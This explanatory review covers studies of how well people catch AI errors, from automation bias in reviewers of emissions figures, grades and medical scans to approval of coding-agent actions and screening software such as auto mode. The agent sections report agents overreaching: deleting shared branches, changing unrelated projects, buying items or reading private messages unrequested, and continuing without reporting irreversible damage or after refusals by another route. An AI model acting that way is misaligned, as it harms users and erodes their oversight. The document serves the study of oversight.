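Some kinds of error are much easier to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Companies divide these emissions into Scope 1 (their own operations), Scope 2 (the electricity they buy) and Scope 3 (everything else along the supply chain). Each participant saw ten tables, one at a time, and marked the claim above each table correct or incorrect (for example, "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI"). The rules for a valid figure were at the bottom of every screen. The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make on such tables.

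| The AI's figure | Participants who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong because of a misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| Wrong because it came from another year or scope in the same table | about 77% |
| Wrong because it broke the rules for what to count | 31% |
| Right, but only by a technical distinction within Scope 2 | 21% |

A reviewer can catch the first two kinds by comparing the claim with the table. The third kind passes that comparison because the number matches the table, so the reviewer has to know why it is the wrong number to use. In the last row, 79 percent of participants made the opposite mistake and rejected a correct answer.

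Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, and participants handled about two-thirds of them correctly. Four of the seven answers were wrong, so someone who rejected every answer without reading it would have scored 57 percent. Participants spent about as long on wrong answers as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), which suggests that they seldom hesitated over errors.

Reviewers can also leave an error in place when the correct answer is in front of them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to grade one student exercise each. The exercise had five answers, already marked correct or incorrect, and came with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made the fair grade 8, and the others saw only one, which made it 2. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to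 be told that the proposed grade came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system.

| Proposed grade of 5 | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair grade, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too generous (fair grade 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

A teacher who left the 5 alone would have been three points off. On average, the teachers removed between a third and a little over half of the error, which they could have found by counting ticks. When the grade was too harsh, they corrected it less if they thought it came from an algorithm. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the algorithm label increased the distance from the correct grade by 0.30 points, or 22 percent. When the grade was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

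The label therefore mattered less than the proposed grade itself. Most of the remaining error was there even when teachers believed a colleague had proposed the grade. Some of that error may reflect the teachers' own ideas about grading, which can't be ruled out because no group graded the same exercise without a proposed grade.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took the algorithm's harshness as a sign of competence, but the evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both versions, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. They also gave these ratings after grading, and, as the technology site Silicon Canals points out, a teacher who has just let a grade stand has a reason to think well of whoever gave it.

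### Medical readers and wrong advice

Researchers documented doctors' failure to catch wrong computer advice well before current AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice on mammograms in 33 to 48 percent of cases. It also cites a 2003 study of electrocardiograms, in which correct advice made physicians more accurate and wrong advice made them far less accurate than they were without advice.

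The standard reference for AI is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the scale that radiologists use to report how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI suggested a category every time. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results by experience:

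| Radiologists | Correct category when the AI was right | Correct category when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the danger in a clinic. The suggestions did not come from a real product and were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and a wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer. The difference between the groups is more informative. When the advice was wrong, very experienced readers resisted it about twice as often as the others, but still got most of those cases wrong.

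Experience protected readers more in a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI, including scans on which the AI had marked an aneurysm that did not exist. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of those scans unremarkable without AI, but only 23 percent with the false mark. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent unremarkable both times. With 30 readings per group, the experiment can't show that experts are immune, and the mammogram study suggests they are not.

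The evidence does not favour choosing reviewers for their familiarity with technology. Among the Greek teachers, the effect of the algorithm label was clearest among those who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or rated their technological literacy highly, although the differences between groups were uncertain. Beck and colleagues had surveyed just under half of their participants about AI a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view of it missed more errors and were less accurate overall, though sceptics rejected more correct answers. The study did not randomly assign attitudes, so making a reviewer more sceptical might not have the same effect.

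### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

If the AI's answer steers the reviewer, one remedy is cognitive forcing, in which the reviewer records a judgment before seeing the answer and can revise the judgment afterward. The answer cannot influence the reviewer's first look at the evidence, and any disagreement becomes obvious.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians, 18 of whom were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before classifying each sound, and the other half classified it both before and after seeing the answer.

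The researchers made the AI worse in stages without telling anyone. It was right in 90 percent of the first ten cases, then 60 percent, then 50, and it was wrong in all of the last ten. In those last ten cases, they also mismatched the sound and its on-screen picture as a further clue that something had broken.

The physicians classified 81 percent of the sounds correctly in the first block, which was worse than the AI alone. In the last block, where the AI was wrong every time, they caught 58 percent of its errors. Cognitive forcing, which made physicians judge each sound before seeing the AI's answer, did not help. In the last block, those physicians scored 52 percent, roughly chance, against 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

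The initial classifications of the physicians who judged first were often right and stayed about equally accurate throughout the experiment. From the second block onwards, they were more accurate than the final answers these physicians gave with AI help. In the last block, changing an answer to agree with the AI could only make a right answer wrong, yet the physicians did so repeatedly.

This may be because their confidence fell from block to block, faster than their trust in the AI, even though their unaided accuracy did not fall. They seem to have taken each disagreement with a machine they believed to be 96 percent accurate as evidence that they were getting worse. Schlicker and colleagues offer this explanation only tentatively, but few physicians suspected the machine. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that it had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked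 directly about changes.

This result does not show that cognitive forcing makes reviewers worse. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the gap in the last block could well be due to chance. The blocks also came in a fixed order, and the mismatched pictures may have affected the two groups differently.

Schlicker and colleagues cite earlier work that was more encouraging. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 199 people chose ingredient substitutions to make meals healthier, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs led people to accept wrong advice less often than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their acceptance of wrong advice.

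Buçinca's experiment compared several ways of slowing people down with displays that included explanations, while the heart-sound trial changed only the order of judgment and advice. The difference between the tasks may matter more. Someone who disagrees with an AI about which ingredient contains more carbohydrate can usually reason it out. A junior doctor who hears no murmur where the AI reports one can replay the recording, but may hear the same thing again and still not know whether the AI is right. Cognitive forcing exposes a disagreement but gives the reviewer no way to settle it, and in the heart-sound trial the AI's advertised accuracy gave reviewers a reason to side with it.

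Cognitive forcing could also make the opposite error, rejecting correct AI suggestions, more common. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026), a review, describes physicians who do this in favour of their first impressions. Writing an impression down might make it harder to abandon. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was usually right, so dismissing its suggestions would often have led to errors.

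The recorded judgments can also help the hospital, whether or not they help the individual reviewer. A hospital that logged them could have seen disagreements between its doctors and the AI increase from one block to the next, even while each doctor thought they had misheard. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect such a shift. Detecting it this way requires a second judgment on every case.

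### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation is supposed to let the reviewer check the AI's reasoning as well as its answer, but this works only if the reviewer can tell a good explanation from a bad one. In a 2024 study by Spitzer and others, cited by Beck and colleagues, misleading explanations reduced people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

Whether explanations help reviewers may depend on whether the reviewers also learn how past cases turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalysed 74 earlier studies of people working with AI advice. When participants got both explanations and feedback on how each case had turned out, the person and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone. When they got explanations without feedback, the pair tended to do worse than the better of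 the two alone. A plausible reason is that feedback teaches people which explanations accompany wrong answers, while without it a fluent explanation makes every answer more persuasive. But the pattern comes from comparing studies that also differed in many other ways, and the paper includes a call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Feedback may not be enough for professionals either. The trade publication DHInsights describes a July 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health* in which doctors followed an AI's classifications even when these contradicted the patient outcomes they had been shown. In much real work, feedback also comes late or never. A radiologist may not learn for a year that a scan she cleared showed a tumour, and a recruiter rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

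Well-calibrated confidence scores let reviewers concentrate on the AI's low-confidence answers. When a well-calibrated AI reports 90 percent confidence, it is right about nine times in ten. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people decide when to trust the AI but did not by themselves make the joint decisions more accurate. To improve accuracy, the reviewer must also know something that the AI does not. If both find the same cases difficult, the reviewer is likely to get the low-confidence cases wrong even after looking harder at them.

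Scores are least useful when the system has broken without anyone knowing. The 96 percent figure the physicians heard described the AI's past performance in validation, not its performance on the recordings in front of them. A score for each case can also mislead, because a faulty sensor or a new type of patient may distort both the AI's answers and its confidence in them.

An AI's answer can also raise the reviewer's confidence without improving the review. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they revised their mammogram readings after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked about as often as they said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust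 in the AI, so they may have become surer of a reading without looking at the image again.

### Evidence, time and the effort of correcting

Reviewers need to see the material behind an answer, because otherwise they can judge only whether it sounds right. They gain most from material the AI did not have. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied the information that professional radiologists received. The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information unavailable to the AI did. This would favour putting the patient's history on a hospital's review screen before adding another panel of AI output.

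Access to the evidence doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors. The Greek teachers had all the evidence they needed, as did some of Bahner's students and the participants who accepted emissions figures that broke the rules shown on their screens.

The evidence for giving reviewers more time is mixed. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. In their own experiment, time spent and accuracy were almost uncorrelated before adjustment. After adjustment for participants' characteristics and the experimental conditions, people who spent longer caught more errors and were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct answers. Participants chose their own pace, so these differences may have arisen because careful people worked more slowly. Extra time is unlikely to help someone who does not know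 the rule the AI has broken.

Reviewers may also approve an answer because approval is less work. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type in the right figure whenever they rejected an answer. These participants rejected fewer answers and missed more errors. The paper's abstract presents this as a warning, but they also rejected fewer correct answers, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66 for the other half. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, accuracy did not differ between the groups. The requirement made people more reluctant to object, which is a problem if missed errors do more harm than false rejections and may be useful if the opposite is true. A compromise would be to let the reviewer flag a suspicious answer with one click and have someone else work out the correction.

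Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 payment if they finished in the most accurate tenth. They did no better than the rest. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely to motivate anyone, but paying people more would not help them recognize a distinction they had never learned.

Another precaution is to have two people review each answer and treat their agreement as a sign of quality. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality when both people have seen the same AI suggestion, because the suggestion can lead them into the same mistake. A second reviewer who works without the AI's answer provides a more independent check.

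### When a person and an AI do better together

Despite these failures, a person and an AI could still be more accurate together than either is alone. Suppose the AI is right on 90 percent of cases and the person on 80 percent, and their errors are unrelated. Both would be wrong on only 2 percent of cases. A reviewer could therefore be right on the other 98 percent, but only by always knowing which of the two to believe when they disagree.

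*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses came in tasks that involved making a decision. Results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing, where a person can keep the good parts of a draft and rewrite the rest.

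Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combining a person with an AI improved performance when the person was better at the task, and reduced it when the AI was better. Someone who is better at the task is probably also better at recognising the AI's mistakes. Review may therefore become a weaker safeguard as AI improves. The experiments used systems from 2023 or earlier, and wherever AI has since overtaken people, a reviewer may be more likely to reduce its accuracy than to improve it.

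More recently, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared how well the three kinds of team handled the difficult task of assessing whether published research in quantitative social science could be reproduced. AI-assisted teams did better than AI-led teams, but no better than people working without AI.

Agarwal and colleagues offer an explanation for why a good AI may add so little. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own readings, and they treated the two as independent evidence. In an invented example of the second mistake, one patient in ten has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31 percent. The AI's reading, taken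 alone, is equally strong evidence. If the two readings were independent, their agreement would raise the odds to 16 to 9, or 64 percent. But if the AI is responding only to the same shadow, its agreement adds nothing and the probability is still 31 percent. The right answer usually lies between these two figures, so a radiologist who treats the readings as independent will be too sure.

The finding that radiologists give AI too little weight seems to contradict the mammogram experiment, in which they followed wrong advice most of the time. The experiments differed in design, and Dratsch's group deliberately built up the AI's credibility before showing the wrong advice. Both results can also be true, because a reviewer can ignore the AI in many cases where it is right and follow it in many where it is wrong. Telling reviewers to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would then reduce one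 kind of error and increase the other.

In a version of the work that covered 227 radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) calculated that, unless the radiologists' mistakes can be corrected, each case should usually go to a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. The first block of the heart-sound trial fits this result, since the AI alone was right on 90 percent of those cases and the physicians using it on 81 percent.

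Sending only some cases to people also leaves them more time for each one. But no person sees the rest, so the sorting rule is itself a safeguard. It is a poor one if it relies only on the AI's confidence, because nobody then reviews the AI's confident mistakes. An organisation could also send people the cases where they know something the AI does not, such as a patient's unusual history. To find out whether the rule was working, it would still need people to judge some of the cases left to the AI without seeing its answers.

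### One review from start to finish

In this invented example, a reviewer checks a figure that an AI has extracted from a food company's annual report. The question is how much the company emitted under Scope 2 in 2024. The rules say that the figure must cover the whole company and be in tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The report contains this table:

| Tonnes of CO2 equivalent | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
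| Scope 1 | 12,400 | 11,900 |
| Scope 2, own factories | 8,300 | 7,900 |
| Scope 2, leased warehouses | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| Total, Scopes 1 and 2 | 22,800 | 22,200 |

The AI's answer of 7,900 tonnes appears in the table, and the year, scope and unit are correct. The answer is wrong because it leaves out the leased warehouses. Only 31 percent of participants in the emissions experiment caught this kind of error.

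1. The reviewer reads the question and the rules while the AI's answer is still hidden. She notes that "whole company" means she may have to add rows together.
2. She finds both Scope 2 rows for 2024, adds 7,900 and 2,400, and records 10,300.
3. She opens the AI's answer and sees 7,900, with a link to the cell it came from. The two answers differ by 2,400.
4. She looks for the source of the difference instead of asking herself whether she or the AI is generally more reliable. The missing 2,400 is exactly the figure for leased warehouses.
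5. She checks her own answer by another route. The total for both scopes is 22,200, and subtracting 11,900 for Scope 1 leaves 10,300.
6. She rejects the AI's answer, enters 10,300 and writes down the reason: "Left out leased warehouses. Figure must cover the whole company."
7. She reports the type of error, because the AI may have done the same with every company that lists leased sites separately. A colleague searches the figures already approved for tables with more than one Scope 2 row.

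If she had seen the AI's answer first, she might have looked for 7,900 in the table, found it under the right year and scope, and approved it. That would have confirmed where the number came from but not whether it answered the question.

The fifth step protects her if she makes the same mistake as the AI. If she had overlooked the warehouses and also written 7,900, the matching answers would have been little evidence that they were right, because both came from misreading the same row. The total would still have exposed the error, since 11,900 and 7,900 add up to only 19,800.

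A heart sound has no total to check against, so a physician who disagrees with the AI needs other evidence, such as an ultrasound scan of the heart or the opinion of a colleague who listens without knowing the physician's or the AI's answer. Both take far more work than a subtraction. Even the emissions review would probably take longer than the roughly 55 seconds participants spent on each table, and a reviewer with thousands of reports could not do it for all of them. She could do the full review wherever a table has several rows for one scope, and let software compare the remaining figures with the printed totals.

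## Approving the actions of AI agents

Someone who supervises an AI agent often has to approve its work in progress, rather than review it once it is complete. The agent's language model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The program around the model carries out the action, sometimes after asking the user for permission, and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. A session may repeat this cycle hundreds of times (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026).

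A permission prompt usually shows the user a command but not what the command will do. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, for example, but the user is approving whatever the script contains. The user must also decide whether the action is something they asked for. In an example the AI company Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused parallel versions of some code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The command itself contained no mistake that a reviewer could have found, but the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

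Steps that each look harmless may also cause harm together. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space. The agent asks to move last year's invoices into a temporary folder, and the user agrees because this deletes nothing. Forty requests later, the agent asks to empty the temporary folder, which sounds just as harmless. To catch the problem, the user has to remember that the invoices are in that folder.

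Some of these mistakes are permanent. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files or of weaknesses that would let them do so. Among the reports of actual or demonstrated harm with a clear outcome, 40 percent described damage that nobody could fully reverse. In most cases that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, so the user could not rely on it to report the damage.

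### How often people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 percent. But when the agent presented a plan of what it intended to do, users rejected it 39 percent of the time.

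Anthropic attributes the high approval rate to approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize actions less as they have to approve many mostly harmless ones. But a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was safe, and the company says most prompts probably are. The rise in the approval rate from 93 to 97 percent doesn't show that users became less careful either, because the agent, its users and the mix of requests may all have changed. Comparing these approvals with users' responses to plans is more useful. People push back when they can evaluate what they are shown, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

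Many users change their settings to avoid permission prompts. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run some commands without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether.

### A test with one dangerous command

To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

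Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its software for screening actions, which blocked 89 percent of them. The published counts are enough to calculate how much the testers' refusals and auto mode's blocks overlapped.

| | Software blocked it | Software allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
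| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed everything the software allowed, they would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943, because they caught about 5 percent of the commands the software missed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the software's block rate stayed flat.

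Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and someone who could lose a real database may read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder.

The decline during sessions is less certain than the overall result. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment at random. If fast clickers were more likely to reach 50 prompts before the command appeared, part of the decline would reflect differences between testers. Still, the researchers who followed Mackworth would have predicted a decline when rare signals appear among many harmless events.

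Anthropic also gives no false rejection rate for the testers or the software in this test. However, its March post reports that an earlier version of auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions in ordinary work. That version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to.

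The same post called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. The August post argues that few people do, but it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems that customers depend on.

The August post also compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so they may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

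No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that auto mode still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites an outside stress test in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the agent's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Neither criticism makes the human result any better. A commercial interest might explain a choice of commands that favored the software, but it is harder to see how it would make 910 people approve a plainly dangerous command.

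### What experienced users do

People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic studied this in February 2026, using records of real work with Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of the agent's work) compared with 5 percent for new users, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Greek Courier's repost of the study.

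Anthropic sees users changing strategy as they gain experience. New users approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop. If experienced users have learned where agents go wrong, they may be using their attention better than someone who reads every request to list a folder's contents.

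The same figures are consistent with growing complacency. An agent that runs without approval can do more in each turn, so interrupting 9 percent of turns could mean fewer interventions per action than interrupting 5 percent did. New users can also stop a bad action by refusing the approval prompt, without interrupting the agent. And most interruptions may not have caught mistakes. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because the user had already got enough help. The study didn't measure how often people should have stepped in, so its figures can't show which reading is right. Both may be true of the same person, who watches the risky parts more closely and everything else less.

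Anthropic concluded that effective oversight would require new infrastructure for monitoring agents after release and new ways for people and AI to manage autonomy together. The agent can do part of this itself by stopping to ask questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code did so more often than users interrupted it. These questions help when the agent is uncertain, but they don't catch mistakes it makes confidently.

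### How people decide on a request

Software practitioners describe a similar mixture of care and haste. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One practitioner complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

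Three-quarters of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and nearly two-thirds said they did so when a request was unexpected. More than half said they would never give an agent administrator access. These rules are sensible, but they depend on recognising a risky request while clicking through safe ones. The answers are also self-reports from volunteers, who may sincerely believe they read prompts carefully even if they don't. The paid testers' results suggest treating such claims with caution, although the two studies involved different people.

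Salerno and colleagues warn developers against treating repeated approval as a preference. Someone who clicks "allow" twenty times before a deadline may want to finish work, not to grant standing permission. Refusals can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued the task another way, and he could not tell whether it was still respecting his limits. He could refuse individual actions but had no clear way to rule out a whole approach.

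Yan's experiment studied people without a software background, who are likely to supervise agents that handle email, travel and money. Each of the 113 participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group reviewed every action. A second group saw only the requests that a model had not already allowed. A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

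| | Approve every action | Software screens actions | User sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group with rules blocked the least overreach, mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which sent most of the decisions back to them. Participants themselves approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. In the private-information category, "never" would have stopped every unwanted action without blocking any required work, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants could not have known this in advance, so keeping their options open was reasonable.

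People who had written rules approved more of the requests that reached them, possibly because they felt the rules had already dealt with the real dangers, but Yan did not test this explanation. The difference between the rules group and the screened group was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so this feeling was a poor guide to how much they had stopped.

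People who approved every action in Yan's experiment caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, about 60 percent compared with 14 percent. It may have helped that there were only 18 prompts, written in plain language and naming the recipient, the amount or the data involved. But the tasks and participants differed too much for the comparison to show whether it did. An experiment could test this by showing the same people the same actions as commands or as descriptions of effects. Yan's participants also had no real money or data at stake, and some overreach, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, may have seemed useful.

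### Choosing what a person approves

Approving each action is only one way to divide decisions between the person, the agent and other software.

| Arrangement | What it asks of the person | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Read every request, work out its effects and remember earlier requests | Effects that the prompt does not show, and harm spread over several steps |
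| Approve a plan | Judge the goal and main steps before work starts | Whether the agent keeps to the plan |
| Set standing rules | Decide in advance which kinds of action to allow or forbid | Allowed actions that are wrong in a particular case |
| Confine the agent | Choose which files, accounts and networks it can reach | Everything it does within those limits |
| Let software screen requests | Set the software's limits and judge the few requests it passes on | Dangerous actions that the software classes as safe |

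A plan gives the user context that single requests lack, and the 39 percent rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans. But approving a plan is risky if the user then assumes that the agent will follow it. A plan to "tidy the database" may also leave out an important deletion.

Confinement needs the least vigilance, because a computer enforces the boundary even when the user is tired. But a tight boundary blocks legitimate work, and users who keep hitting it may turn it off. If the boundary is loose, it gives little protection. One of Salerno's interviewees, for example, asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to the whole workspace, and it changed other projects too, which its permissions allowed.

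If software screens an agent's actions first, a larger share of the ones a person reviews will be dangerous. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and the software performs as Anthropic reported in March. It would flag about 40 harmless actions and 8 of the dangerous ones, and let the other 2 through. One in six of the flagged actions would be dangerous, compared with one in a thousand of all actions, so a person reviewing them would have much more reason to read each request. Auto mode, however, normally returns a blocked action to the agent instead of sending it straight to a person. The agent then looks for a safer method or asks the user. Auto mode goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

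Choosing more carefully which requests people see does not guarantee that they will make better decisions. In Yan's experiment, the software sent participants all seven overreach actions and only three others, yet they still approved 46 percent of the overreach. If human approval is meant to stop such actions, the software may have to block some of them outright, as auto mode does with attempts to send code or secrets to an outside destination.

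Zhong and colleagues propose having the user decide after seeing what the agent did. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. It asks for permission during the work only when the agent tries to reach files such as private keys, because reading a secret cannot be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and YoloFS held the changes in the other 3 for the user to review. The developers ran this evaluation themselves, and holding a harmful change for review does not establish that a user will reject it. The final check is still a review of finished output, with the error rates of such reviews. YoloFS also cannot undo a sent email or a bank transfer.

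### Does agent design weaken the supervisor?

Most of these arrangements assume that a person can exercise good judgment if the software asks for approval at the right time. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using agents weakens that judgment. They claim that neither testing beforehand nor checking the final output can catch every error an agent makes, so a person must supervise it while it runs. But that person is usually trying to get their own work done, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so the user starts approving by habit.

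According to the paper, people who oversee a task instead of doing it, like Bainbridge's plant operators, gradually lose the skill they need to judge how well the machine does it.

Developers often use people's approval to train their models. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may reward confident, skimmable explanations, which make careless approval easier. This could happen without anyone intending it whenever a company counts an approval as evidence of good work.

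Mitchell and colleagues want developers to treat the supervisor's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. Agents could use cognitive forcing, group related actions for review, and require explicit confirmation only before consequential steps. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also assign approval to someone who doesn't benefit from approving quickly, which would remove the conflict of interest for a programmer with a deadline in three hours.

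Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages to read, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they reply that tired users will not read them. Salerno's survey supports this, since 42 percent of respondents sometimes skimped on reading the agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or given too much information, though many of them also wanted permanent logs. A third objection is that better-aligned AI will make close supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that approval by inattentive users is a poor signal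 for training such systems.

The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Anthropic's test supports the claim that attention fails during a session, but it does not show a lasting loss of judgment, since a tired person may recover after a night's sleep. The paper's evidence for a lasting loss comes from research on other uses of AI, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, and from users' own accounts. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no clear loss of skill. The training loop is a plausible mechanism, which the paper calls "potential". Testing it would require training some agents on approvals from rested users and others on approvals from tired users, then comparing the agents' explanations.

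There is a more basic disagreement about whether a person should make these decisions at all. If software blocks most dangerous commands and people catch one in seven, an employer may protect its systems better by improving the software than by scheduling breaks for people. Being able to undo an agent's changes afterwards also weakens the paper's premise that supervision must happen in real time. But someone must still set the software's limits and notice when it starts to fail, which requires the knowledge of the work that Mitchell and colleagues fear people will lose. Their proposal that people regularly do the task without AI would therefore remain useful even if software handled all routine approvals.

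## Measuring whether a supervisor catches errors

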